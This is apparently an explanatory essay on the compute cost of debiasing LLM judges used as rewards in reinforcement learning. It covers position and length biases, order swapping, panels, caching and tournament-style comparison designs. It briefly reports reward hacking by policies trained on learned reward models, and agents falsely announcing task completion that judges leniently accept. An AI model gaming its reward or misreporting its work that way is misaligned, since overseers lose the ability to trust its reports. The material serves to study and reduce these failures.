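# The compute cost of debiased AI judges in reinforcement learning, and whether cheaper substitutes keep the debiasing

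## AI judges as reward functions and the biases that extra calls correct

Developers of large language models usually finish training with reinforcement learning. The model answers many prompts, each answer receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For a sum or a piece of code, a short program can compute the reward by checking the result against a known answer or running tests. No such program exists for a cover letter or a piece of advice, so developers commonly have a second language model, the judge, grade the answer. Judges have known biases. The usual remedies are to judge a pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time, to ask several judges, or to let the judge reason at length before it decides. All of these require more computation for every answer.

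### One training step

The *policy* is the model being trained, and a *rollout* is one complete answer it produces during training. For an agent that operates a computer, a rollout is the whole record of its actions. *RankBuffer* (2026), a paper on using AI judges to reward open-ended writing, has a typical small set-up. The policy is Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and it samples eight rollouts for each prompt, called a *group*. A larger Qwen3 model judges the group, and its verdicts become eight rewards.

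The training algorithm there is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which many developers now use. GRPO ignores the absolute size of a reward and asks only how a rollout did against the others in its group. The result is the rollout's *advantage*, which DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, computed for a group of G rollouts as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

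Suppose the judge scores out of nine and gives the eight rollouts 7, 5, 6, 5, 4, 6, 8 and 7. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.22. The seventh rollout gets an advantage of about +1.63, the fifth gets about −1.63, and the third and sixth get zero. The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rollouts with positive advantages and lowers it in those with negative ones. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move the policy. At the next step, the slightly changed policy writes new rollouts, which the judge must also score.

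Recipes differ in how they compare rewards within a group. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes runs that subtract the group mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) compared each rollout's reward with the mean reward of the others in its group. All of these versions use differences within the group, so whether a judge's error does harm depends on how it affects those differences.

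If a judge scores all eight rollouts two points too high, the mean also rises by two and every advantage stays the same. An error that affects only some of the rollouts does change the advantages. For example, if the judge adds two points to any answer with bullet points, and the second and fifth rollouts have them, the scores become 7, 7, 6, 5, 6, 6, 8 and 7, with a mean of 6.5. The second rollout was a point below the mean and is now half a point above it, so the update makes it more likely. The third and sixth rollouts fall below the mean although their scores haven't changed, so the update makes them less likely. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that if all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero. The policy then gets no learning signal from that group, and the compute used to judge it is wasted.

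### Tasks without an answer key

DeepSeek-AI used only rule-based rewards to train its reasoning model on mathematics, code and logic. A program compared the policy's boxed final answer with the correct one, or ran its code against prepared tests. The company avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen policies produce poor outputs that such models score highly, a failure known as *reward hacking*. It had no rules for checking answers to general prompts, so it used reward models there, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its second reinforcement-learning stage, because more steps risked reward hacking.

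Some tasks lack a rule because they depend on qualities such as tone, politeness or creativity, which are hard to pin down as a single correct response (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write the ideal one. Other tasks have a definite outcome but still lack a practical checker. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that operate websites, phones and desktop software. Whether such an agent changed the right setting is a matter of fact, but programmers have written checkers for only a handful of curated tasks, and human graders cannot keep up with the volume.

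Developers can have the judge score specific criteria so that its verdict relies less on a general impression. For each question, Bhattarai and colleagues gave their judge a rubric of five to ten weighted criteria and a source passage that the policy never saw. The judge awarded points for each criterion, and the reward was the share of available points earned. The judge still has to read every rollout under this method.

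### Scores, comparisons and single numbers

In *pointwise* judging, the judge grades each answer on its own. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, had judges give whole-number grades from 0 to 9. These grades distinguish rollouts only coarsely, so for training they used the expected score, the average of the possible grades weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each.

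In *pairwise* judging the judge sees two answers to the same prompt and says which is better, or by how much. The judge that NVIDIA used for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reads the conversation and two candidate replies and reasons through their strengths and weaknesses. It then writes a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 for each reply and a ranking score from 1 to 6 for the pair. Comparisons suit group-relative training well. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, rewrote the leave-one-out advantage for K rollouts as

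$$A_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}(r_i - r_j)$$

Only differences between rewards appear on the right-hand side, so a judge that can estimate those never needs an absolute scale.

There is some evidence that ranking answers against each other helps. *RankBuffer* argues that pointwise scores for open-ended answers are hard to calibrate and tend to bunch together within a group, which leaves GRPO little difference to learn from. Its ranking-based rewards beat the best pointwise method by 3.83 points on average over four chat and writing benchmarks. But the same Qwen model served as judge in training and on the benchmarks, so part of the gain may come from fitting that judge's preferences more closely. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) uses the term "pairwise–pointwise gap" for cases in which a judge's forced choice between two answers looks decisive while its separate scores for them barely differ.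 In training, such a gap would let a negligible difference push the policy clearly toward one answer. A more practical drawback is that a group contains many more pairs than rollouts, which is why Liu, Yu and colleagues mostly kept to pointwise scores.

Both kinds of judge usually generate their verdict as text, one token at a time, and a program then extracts the grade or the winner. A *scalar reward model* outputs a single number instead. Developers typically build one by taking a pretrained language model and replacing the output layer that predicts the next token with a small "head" that turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer into that number. The model processes the text once and generates no tokens, so it is far faster than a judge that generates a long verdict.

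The single number comes with no reasons, and Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) write in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that models which generate their evaluation cope better with unfamiliar material. Xu and colleagues cite results from the hard portion of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model notices small differences in content and resists attractive style. A leading scalar model with 8 billion parameters picked the better answer 46.6% of the time, worse than chance, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasoned before its verdict, did so 78.9% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 is also much larger, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the reasoning and how much from size.

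### Position bias and content bias

*Position bias* is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. For example, a judge may prefer answer X when X comes first and answer Y when Y comes first, so its verdicts don't show which answer is better. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) calls this a position flip and finds that verdicts on such pairs are close to chance. The bias varies considerably between models. *BayesJudge* (2026) found it negligible in DeepSeek-V4-Flash but strong in Claude Haiku 4.5, which favoured the second answer. Position bias only affects pairwise judging, because a judge that sees one answer at a time has no pair to order.

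*Content bias* is a judge's tendency to favour some property of an answer other than its quality. Length is the standard example. Of two correct answers, the judge gives the higher mark to the one that repeats itself in an extra closing paragraph, a pattern that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists as verbosity bias. Sun and colleagues tested 27 judges and found a version that matters for agents, a shared leniency towards runs in which the agent falsely announces that it has completed the task.

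Judges may also favour text that they generated themselves. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reviews evidence that they favour any text they find highly predictable, and so reward familiarity where they should reward accuracy. Group-relative training cancels part of this bias, because all the rollouts in a group come from one policy, and a uniform bonus for that policy's style raises each score and the group mean equally. Rollouts that show the favoured style most strongly still get extra credit.

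Position bias and a bias toward long or confident answers harm training in different ways. Position bias acts mostly as noise, because the rollouts in a group are samples from the same policy and no type of answer lands in the favoured slot more often than another. It makes the advantage estimates noisier and slows learning, but the policy cannot exploit it. The policy can, however, learn to write longer answers or to claim success more confidently, and if the judge rewards that, each update pushes the policy a little further in the same direction.

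Three corrections buy relief from these biases with extra computation.

- **Order swapping** has the judge compare a pair in both orders and then combines the two verdicts, often by recording a tie when they disagree. It targets position bias and leaves content bias alone, since a padded answer is just as padded in second place.
- **A panel** puts the same answer before several different judges and pools their verdicts. It targets content biases peculiar to one model or model family, such as the family preference that *Who Judges Matters* (2026) measures, and it can do little about a leniency that all the judges share.
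- **A reasoning judge** writes out an analysis before its verdict, in the hope that working through the substance will loosen the hold of surface features. The main target is content bias, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends the method against position bias too.

Developers can combine these corrections. For example, showing a pair of responses in both orders to each of three reasoning judges takes six long calls instead of one short one.

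### From thousands of verdicts to millions

Researchers developed most of these corrections for evaluation, where they add little compute. In a typical recent case, *Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation for Memory-Efficient LLM Alignment* (2026) compares models on 500 prompts and judges every pair of responses in both orders, which takes 1,000 judge calls for each pair of models. The full *OSReward* benchmark has 1,019 agent runs. Doubling or tripling the number of calls is manageable at this scale, and an evaluation can run overnight.

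Bhattarai and colleagues sampled 32 rollouts for each of 64 prompts, so each training step needed 2,048 judge calls, about twice as many as that whole evaluation. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024, which means the judge graded at least 1.2 million rollouts. DeepSeek-AI's rule-based run used 512 rollouts at each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million. Programs checked those answers using almost no compute, whereas a judge would have had to read every one.

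The judge's speed also matters during training, because the update cannot begin until the rewards arrive. Bhattarai and colleagues report that judge calls took up most of the elapsed time of each step. Some of the work can be done before training. They used a larger model than the judge to write their rubrics once, in advance. The judge still has to score the rollouts during training, because they do not exist before then.

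*JURY-RL* (2026) identifies two difficulties with using an outside judge as the reward: it takes heavy computation, and the judge's biases may pass into the training signal. Reducing the bias with extra judge calls adds to the computation. In an evaluation, a biased judge produces a wrong score, and someone can rerun the test with a better judge. In training, the bias ends up in the policy, so there is a stronger case for correcting it, but each correction takes a thousand times as much compute. Developers still use judges in training despite these difficulties. NVIDIA used its judge throughout the main mixed-task reinforcement-learning stage of *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), and again in a separate final stage.

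Anyone planning such a run needs to know how many calls and tokens each correction uses per rollout. They also need to know whether a method that uses less compute, such as judging only some of the rollouts or training a scalar reward model on the debiased judge's verdicts, still corrects the bias after a policy has spent a million rollouts learning what that method rewards.

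## Counting what it costs to judge one rollout

The compute needed to judge a rollout depends on how many times the training program calls a judge, how many tokens the judge reads and writes per call, and how much compute each token takes. The increases from separate bias corrections multiply, so a few corrections together can take ten times as much compute as the policy they help to train.

### From corrections to judge calls

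For a single rollout,

$$\text{calls per rollout} = \text{comparisons} \times \text{orders} \times \text{judges} \times \text{samples} \times \text{criteria}$$

A pointwise judge evaluates each rollout once, which counts as one comparison per rollout. The count is also one if the judge compares each rollout with a single fixed reference answer. If the judge compares every pair in a group of G rollouts, it makes G(G−1)/2 comparisons, or (G−1)/2 per rollout. For a group of eight, that is 3.5 per rollout.

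Order swapping sets the second factor to two. The third is the size of the panel. Samples are repeated requests to the same judge with the same question, which average out randomness in its verdicts. The last factor is one if the judge marks the whole rubric in a single call. If each criterion had its own call, a rubric of five to ten criteria, like the one Bhattarai and colleagues used, would multiply the calls by five to ten. Judging every step of an agent's work separately also multiplies the calls.

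Each call then costs

$$\text{cost per call} = T_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + T_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}$$

T_in is the number of tokens in the judge's input, which contains its instructions, the rubric, the prompt and one or two answers. T_out is the number of tokens it generates, including any reasoning. The two rates p can be in operations, GPU-seconds or dollars per token.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP2DPO*, published nearly the same formula for labelling 59,960 stored pairs of answers before training. They used three judges and three versions of the prompt, so each pair took nine calls, about 540,000 in total. They made those labels once and could reuse them for every model they trained, whereas judging in reinforcement learning has to start again with each run.

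Their formula also includes a multiplier for retries, since some requests fail and some verdicts are in a format the program can't read. A training loop needs the same allowance or a rule for unreadable verdicts. Relax, an open-source training framework, has such a rule in redai-infra's *Generative Reward Model (GenRM) Example*. The judge must reply with exactly "1" for the rollout to earn its reward, and a reply of "Yes" scores zero. This avoids a retry but puts an error into the reward.

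### What a token costs

A common estimate is that a language model with N parameters performs about 2N arithmetic operations for each token it processes, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training on a token takes about 6N operations, with 2N for the forward pass and about 4N for the backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter. The estimate is too low for very long inputs because it leaves out most of the attention mechanism's computation, which grows with the length of the text.

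Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, N is the number of parameters active per token. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Wang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) used one such model, gpt-oss-120B, as the judge in a run whose compute use is given below. The model has 116.8 billion parameters but activates only 5.1 billion per token, so it does less arithmetic per token than an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model. It still needs enough memory for all 116.8 billion, which took up a whole GPU in that run.

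The estimate treats input and generated tokens alike, which understates the GPU time that generated tokens take. A model processes its input in parallel, so the GPU can fetch the parameters from memory once and apply them to thousands of tokens. The model generates output one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it, and the GPU must fetch the parameters again for each one. Its arithmetic units spend much of that time waiting for memory. Servers reduce this idle time by generating text for many requests at once, so that one fetch serves them all. But each request needs memory for its own context, which limits how many can run together.

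Providers therefore charge more for output tokens than for input tokens, between three and eight times as much for the five models here. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), a linguistics paper, lists GPT-5 at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at $3 and $15 for shorter prompts. In *Writing-RL*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) paid $0.40 and $1.20 for Qwen-Plus. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give $0.04 and $0.20 for an open model with 8 or 9 billion parameters, and $0.25 and $2 for GPT-5-mini. Prices like these go out of date quickly.

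Output can therefore account for most of the bill even when it is a minority of the tokens. *An Embarrassingly Simple Data Selection Strategy for Million-Scale Multi-Modal Instruction-Tuning* (2025) describes a labelling job in which GPT-4o generated 218 million tokens at $10 per million and read between 462 and 856 million at $2.50 per million, depending on how the provider counts images. The bill came to between $3,340 and $4,320. Output was at least half of that, but at most a third of the tokens. The provider's batch service would have roughly halved the bill. But batch services can take hours to return results, so they suit labelling in advance better than training, where each update has to wait for the rewards.

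### A worked example

Suppose a run uses 512 prompts per step, eight rollouts per prompt and 1,000 steps, for a total of 4,096,000 rollouts. The policy and the judge each have N = 8 billion parameters. Each prompt is 500 tokens long, each answer is 800, and the judge's rubric and instructions are 400.

For each rollout, the policy processes 500 + 800 = 1,300 tokens. Generating the rollout takes 1,300 × 2N = 2,600N operations and training on it takes 1,300 × 6N = 7,800N, for a total of 10,400N.

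A pointwise judge that gives a score without reasoning reads 400 + 500 + 800 = 1,700 tokens, which takes 3,400N operations. This adds about a third (3,400 / 10,400) to the policy's compute.

If the judge instead compares all pairs in both orders, a group of eight has 28 pairs and needs 56 calls, or seven per rollout. Each call now contains two answers, so it has 400 + 500 + 1,600 = 2,500 tokens and takes 5,000N operations. Seven calls take 35,000N, about 3.4 times the policy's compute. A panel of three such judges makes 21 calls per rollout and takes 105,000N, about 10 times the policy's compute. If each judge also reasons for 1,000 tokens, a call takes 3,500 × 2N = 7,000N, and 21 calls take 147,000N, about 14 times the policy's compute. At 21 calls per rollout, the whole run needs 86 million judge calls.

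The table adds the cost in dollars at two of the prices above. It ignores the few tokens of the verdict itself.

| Judging method | Calls per rollout | Judge operations ÷ policy operations (8B judges) | Cost of the run at small open-model prices | Cost of the run at GPT-5 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, no reasoning | 1 | 0.33 | $280 | $8,700 |
| All pairs, both orders | 7 | 3.4 | $2,900 | $90,000 |
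| All pairs, both orders, three judges | 21 | 10 | $8,600 | $269,000 |
| The same, with 1,000 reasoning tokens per call | 21 | 14 | $25,800 | $1,130,000 |

Reasoning raises the operation count by only 40%, but it triples the cost at the small model's prices and more than quadruples it at GPT-5's. A budget based on operation counts alone would therefore be far too low for a run that uses reasoning.

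The same arithmetic works for other sizes. If the judge has N_J parameters and processes T_J tokens per call, and the policy has N_P parameters and processes T_P tokens per rollout, then

$$\frac{\text{judge operations}}{\text{policy operations}} = \text{calls per rollout} \times \frac{2\,N_J\,T_J}{8\,N_P\,T_P}$$

Developers often choose a judge larger than the policy. With a 70-billion-parameter judge, every ratio in the table is 8.75 times as large, and even plain pointwise scoring takes nearly three times as much compute as the policy.

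Other choices make the judge's share smaller. Many training recipes also run each rollout through a frozen copy of the original model to check how far the policy has drifted. That adds 2N per token to the policy's compute and lowers the pointwise judge's share from a third to about a quarter. Long reasoning by the policy lowers the share much more. If the policy generates 4,000 reasoning tokens before its 800-token answer, and the judge reads only the answer, pointwise judging adds 8% and the most compute-intensive method in the table takes about 3.5 times the policy's compute.

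The judge in the Relax example reads even less. Rollouts can run to 8,192 tokens, but the judge receives only the text after the marker "Answer:", or the last 300 characters if there is no marker. This works because the judge only has to compare a mathematical result with a known answer, whereas a judge of essays has to read the whole essay.

### What caching saves

The 56 calls for one group all contain the same rubric and prompt, and each answer appears in 14 of them. A server can avoid much of this repeated computation with *prefix caching*. The values a language model computes for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two requests begin with the same words, the server can keep the values for those words from one request and reuse them in the other.

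Without caching, the judge processes 56 × 2,500 = 140,000 input tokens per group. Suppose that each request starts with the rubric and prompt, followed by the two answers. With caching, the server has to process:

- the rubric and prompt once, 900 tokens;
- each of the eight answers once in first place, 8 × 800 = 6,400 tokens;
- the second answer in every call, 56 × 800 = 44,800 tokens.

The total is 52,100 tokens, a 63% reduction. The judge's compute falls from 3.4 times the policy's to about 1.25 times. The second answers account for most of what remains. The server can't reuse their values because each one follows a different first answer.

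The amount of compute saved depends on the order of the text in the prompt. If the answers came before the rubric, the calls would share a much shorter prefix. When a judge marks criteria one at a time, the criterion should come last so that the server can reuse the values it has already computed for the whole answer.

The corrections also differ in how much compute caching saves. Repeated samples from one judge share their entire input, so each extra sample requires little compute beyond generating its own tokens. Caching saves nothing across the members of a panel, since each model must compute its own values. It saves little when swapping the order of a single pair, because it removes only the 900 tokens of the repeated rubric and prompt from the 5,000 in the two calls. The large saving in the example comes from judging all the pairs of a group together.

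Caching doesn't reduce the number of generated tokens. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning per call, each judge generates 56,000 tokens per group, more than the input left after caching. Caching lowers the most compute-intensive method in the table from 14 times the policy's compute to about 8 times, but generated tokens, which are slower, make up a larger share of what remains.

Wan and colleagues checked the effect in their server's logs. Their judge evaluates an agent that operates a computer, and one of its components asks a series of questions over up to eight rounds, with a context that grows each time. In each round, the number of cached tokens equalled the length of the previous request, so the server processed only as much new input in total as the longest request contained. Wan and colleagues counted cached tokens as requiring no operations, which is reasonable for a small model on one's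 own GPUs. Commercial providers usually charge a reduced rate for cached tokens, so the saving in dollars is smaller than the saving in operations.

### Operations, GPU-hours, money and waiting

An operation count is useful for comparing designs before running them. Dividing it by the speed the GPUs sustain gives the compute time in GPU-hours. The policy in the worked example needs about 3.4 × 10²⁰ operations over the whole run. At a sustained 400 trillion operations per second per GPU, that takes about 237 GPU-hours, and the pointwise judge adds 77. A real run would take longer, because generation is slower than this and GPUs spend time waiting for one another.

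GPU-hours include that waiting, so they depend on how well a judging method is engineered as well as how much compute it needs. A judge that sends its requests one after another would use more GPU-hours than a judge that needs the same compute but sends them in parallel. For this reason, Wan and colleagues compared judges by the price of their tokens.

Judging can also be inexpensive but slow. The linguistics project classified 143,933 lines of text with GPT-5 for about $104, but this took 58.6 hours. At that pace, one verdict for each of the 4.1 million rollouts in the example would take more than two months. A training program has to send many more requests in parallel.

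Wang and colleagues report the time and hardware used for training runs with and without a judge. Their policy was an agent that answers questions by searching a text collection. A program set the reward by comparing the final answer with a known one, and the judge assessed each search so that useful searches received more of the credit. Both runs lasted 200 steps, with 128 rollouts per step. Standard GRPO took 8.8 hours on four GPUs, while the version with the judge took 11.7 hours on five, one of which was reserved for the judge.

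Wang and colleagues correctly describe this as about a 33% increase in elapsed time. GPU-hours increased by 66%, from 4 × 8.8 = 35.2 to 5 × 11.7 = 58.5. The judge's GPU accounts for 11.7 of the additional 23.3 GPU-hours. The other 11.6 come from the four original GPUs, which were in use for 2.9 hours longer. They probably spent some of that time waiting for verdicts, although the two policies may also have searched for different lengths of time.

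The larger of the two policies scored 31.38 with the judge and 29.88 without it. Both versions trained for the same number of steps, so the one with the judge used more compute. It isn't clear how much of the gap would remain if standard GRPO also had 66% more GPU-hours.

Lei and colleagues trained models to write long articles and used Qwen-Plus, through a paid API, to compare each article with one reference. They always showed the policy's article second, which avoided a second call with the order reversed. A run of about 400 steps with 32 articles each took 24 hours on eight GPUs and cost $53.50 in judge fees, or about 0.4 cents per article. At $0.40 per million input tokens, that would buy roughly 10,000 tokens, a plausible length for two long articles and a short explanation.

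The judge was a small part of the total cost. If a GPU-hour costs $2, the 192 GPU-hours of training cost $384, about seven times as much as the judge. Two corrections would have raised the judge's share. Asking in both orders would have doubled the fees to about $107. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which agreed with human judges more often in the team's own test (0.82 against 0.75), cost 7.5 times as much for input and 12.5 times as much for output. With the same number of tokens, it would have cost between $400 and $670 per run, more than the GPUs. The team also spent $609 on API fees to prepare the training data, which later runs can reuse.

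*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 120 million API tokens and 288 GPU-hours for an 80-step run with GPT-5 as the judge. At the GPT-5 prices above, those tokens would cost $150 if all were input and $1,200 if all were output, so the total is a poor guide to cost without the split. Replacing the GPT-5 judge with a system that chose among small reward models and checking programs reduced usage to 23.7 million tokens and 72 GPU-hours per run.

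GPU-hours fell by three quarters even though GPT-5 runs on the provider's hardware, most likely because the team's own GPUs had been idle while waiting for GPT-5's verdicts. Policies trained with the GPT-5 judge also wrote longer answers, which take longer to generate.

### Where the judge runs and when

A developer who doesn't rent a judge needs GPUs to run it. One option is a dedicated judge cluster, a set of GPUs that hold only the judge and answer requests from the training program over a network. The judge stays in memory, several training runs can share it, and the developer can resize the cluster without changing the rest of the system. Liu, Yu and colleagues used as many GPU nodes for their judges as for the policy.

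A dedicated cluster is hard to size because the work arrives in bursts. In the version of the worked example that uses the most compute, each step produces 4,096 rollouts and 86,000 judge calls, and the judges generate 86 million tokens of reasoning. If one GPU generates 10,000 tokens per second, this takes about 8,600 GPU-seconds, not counting the time to process the input. Finishing within a minute would take about 143 GPUs, which would then sit idle until the next batch of rollouts. If the judging could be spread over a ten-minute step, about 14 GPUs would be enough.

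Developers can run generation, judging and training at the same time on different batches. The policy then trains on rollouts from a slightly older version of itself, which can make training less stable if the delay is too long.

Another option is to let the judge and the policy take turns on the same GPUs. The Relax documentation describes both arrangements for a 4-billion-parameter policy and a 30-billion-parameter judge on a machine with eight GPUs. In the dedicated layout, one GPU holds the judge, three generate rollouts, two train the policy and two do supporting calculations. In the time-shared layout, the judge and the rollout generator either divide the eight GPUs between them or share the memory of all eight. When the rewards are ready, both move out of GPU memory and all eight GPUs train the policy.

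redai-infra recommend time-sharing, because a dedicated judge GPU is idle during training. The drawback is that the system has to move large models in and out of memory at every step, and it can't judge one batch while it trains on another. Time-sharing therefore suits a small cluster better than a large one that can keep all its parts busy.

The judge can also start before the rollout is complete, and Wan and colleagues designed theirs to do so. When an agent that operates a computer takes an action, the GPUs that run the policy wait while the computer carries it out. Two parts of the judge use that time, one to describe how the screen changed and the other to identify what the agent clicked on. Neither depends on the agent's later actions. When the agent finishes, the judge already has a written timeline of the whole attempt, and only the final assessment remains.

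They trained the same policy with and without this overlap on three groups of tasks. When all the judging came at the end, each round of interaction took 58.5 seconds on average, including 18.3 seconds of overhead, time that neither the policy nor the computer was using. Most of that was waiting for the judge. With overlap, the overhead fell to 7.9 seconds and the round to 48.8. The gain was largest for tasks in the Chrome browser, where overhead fell from 24.1 seconds to 8.1, and smallest for operating-system tasks, where it fell from 10.2 to 6.2.

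Overlap cut overhead by 57%, which shortened each round by 17%, but it doesn't reduce the number of calls or tokens. A judge of written answers can overlap less of its work, because it usually needs the whole answer before it can begin. A pointwise judge can still score the short rollouts in a group while the policy is writing the long ones, but a pairwise judge has to wait until both answers in a pair are finished. If it compares all pairs in a group of eight, the slowest rollout holds up seven of the 28 comparisons, or 14 calls when the judge is given each pair in both orders.

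## Order swapping and the number of comparisons per prompt

The 56 judge calls per group in the worked example come from comparing all 28 pairs and asking about each pair in both orders, two choices that a developer can change independently. Asking in both orders doubles the calls whatever the group size, while the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size, from 120 pairs in a group of 16 to 496 in a group of 32. *IRPM* (2026) gives this growth as a reason to train judges that score one answer at a time, and Liu, Yu and colleagues found that pairwise training took about six times as long.

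### Designs with fewer comparisons

The simplest way to reduce the number of comparisons is to compare each rollout with one reference answer, the anchor. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *ArenaRL* for agents that plan trips. The policy generates the anchor by greedy decoding (always taking the most probable next token) and samples the other seven rollouts with more randomness, so seven comparisons cover the group. However, two rollouts that both beat the anchor by a wide margin are hard to tell apart.

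A knockout tournament also takes seven comparisons (four, then two, then one). *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives each rollout a point per win, so the eight rollouts finish on 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 points. Half the group ends up with the same reward, and the draw affects who is in that half. Even with a judge that never makes a mistake, the second-best rollout meets the best one in the first round one time in seven and gets nothing. *An Analysis of Tournament Structure* (2016) similarly found that single elimination in eight-player tournaments identified the winner reliably but not the places below. *Tournament-GRPO* therefore runs several knockouts per group, each with a new random draw, and adds up the points.

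Zhang and colleagues instead used the seven anchor comparisons to rank the rollouts, then ran a seeded knockout in which the top-ranked rollouts could meet only in later rounds. This took 14 comparisons in total. *ArenaFlow* (2026) has since adopted the same format. Zhang and colleagues also tried a double-elimination format, in which a rollout goes out after two defeats, and a Swiss format, in which rollouts with equal records meet over three rounds. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy under five designs and measured how often its travel plans beat a fixed set of baseline answers.

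| Design, for eight rollouts | Calls in one order | Calls in both orders | Win rate of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 7 | 14 | 27.8% |
| Swiss | 12 | 24 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 28 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 28 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 56 | 32.9% |

All five designs improved on the starting model's 16.4% win rate, and the seeded knockout came within half a percentage point of all pairs with half the calls. The ranking of the designs is uncertain because the test had 250 tasks, which gives each win rate a margin of error of about six percentage points. Even the gap between the anchor and all pairs could be due to chance.

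Yang and colleagues timed their runs, in which a 7-billion-parameter policy model wrote research reports. A 72-billion-parameter judge both provided the rewards and scored the final benchmark.

| Reward | Calls per group | Training time (hours) | Score at step 600 | Score at step 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, mean of five versions | 8 | 11.5 | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| One knockout | 7 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
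| Two knockouts | 14 | 62.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 67.8 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 73.1 | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 | 46.3 | 50.6 |

Each row except the first is a single run. Three knockouts gave the best score at step 600 but the worst tournament score at step 1,100, so differences of several points between runs probably mean little. The best of the five pointwise versions reached 50.7 at step 1,100, level with all pairs. These results seem to support only the conclusion that a couple of knockouts do about as well as all pairs.

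The run with one knockout took five times as long as the run with pointwise scoring, even though it needs fewer calls. Each further knockout added only three to five hours, so the number of calls explains little of the gap. Comparison prompts contain two long reports instead of one, and the rounds of a knockout have to run one after another. But comparing all pairs needs no rounds and was the slowest method, so something else must have contributed, perhaps longer reports from the policies trained this way.

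Comparison rewards also make a training run harder to monitor. The average win rate over all pairs in a group is always one half, however good the policy becomes, so the reward curve can't show progress. Yang and colleagues had to track it with a separate benchmark.

### Whether a pair needs both orders

Suppose answer X is better than answer Y by an amount d on the judge's scale, and the judge adds b to whichever answer comes first. The judge then puts X ahead by d + b when X comes first and by d − b when X comes second. The average of the two is d. *BayesJudge* proves the equivalent result for the odds that the judge gives each answer: judging both orders separates the preference from the position bias, which a single order can't do because it gives only their sum.

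Training has a weaker requirement than measuring a single pair, since it averages over a very large number of pairs. If the program picks the order at random and makes one call, it gets d + b half the time and d − b the other half. This is right on average but noisier than averaging both orders. If σ² is the variance of the judge's own random error on a call, one call in random order has variance σ² + b², while the average of two orders has variance σ²/2. If the program always puts the same kind of answer first, such as the newer model's, it gets d + b every time, and averaging does not remove b.

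Within a group, the program can do better than a coin toss. Consider three ways to compare all 28 pairs once each:

- If the lower-numbered rollout always goes first, rollout 1 is first in all seven of its comparisons and rollout 8 in none, so their average leads shift by +b and −b. The policy can't exploit this, but it is a lot of noise.
- If the program draws the order at random for each pair, the typical shift is b/√7, or about 0.38b.
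- If it follows a schedule in which every rollout goes first in three or four of its seven comparisons, the shift is only b/7.

Asking in both orders removes that last seventh, for 28 more calls.

Order bias is even easier to remove with an anchor. If the anchor always comes first and isn't itself one of the rewarded rollouts, every rollout's score contains the same −b, and subtracting the group mean cancels it. Lei and colleagues always showed the policy's article second, and by this reasoning they lost little by not swapping the order. A fixed order also takes little compute with prefix caching. With the worked example's sizes, the server processes the rubric, prompt and anchor once and then each of the eight rollouts, for a total of 8,100 tokens, compared with 7,300 for pointwise scoring. Adding the reverse order raises the total to 20,900, because the server must process the anchor again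 after each rollout.

Two calls can compare a rollout with one opponent in both orders or with two opponents once each. A rollout's lead over one opponent is an uncertain guide to its standing in the group, because that opponent may be unusually good or bad. If τ² is the variance of quality within the group, judging one opponent in both orders leaves a variance of τ² + σ²/2. Judging two opponents once each, in random order, leaves roughly (τ² + σ² + b²)/2. Using two opponents is therefore better when τ² is greater than b², meaning that the standard deviation of quality exceeds the position bias. If the rollout goes first against one opponent and second against the other, b cancels and using two opponents is always better.

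When the program has already compared every pair, there are no new opponents to add, so the alternative to swapping is to train on more prompts. Without caching, a group in the worked example takes 223,200N operations with one call per pair and 363,200N with two, including the policy's own work. The extra compute used for swapping would be enough to train on 63% more groups with one call per pair.

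This assumes that the judge's bias, b, is the same for every pair. If the bias varies between pairs, a balanced schedule cancels only the part they have in common, but asking about each pair in both orders still cancels all of it.

### Hard verdicts and rescaled rewards

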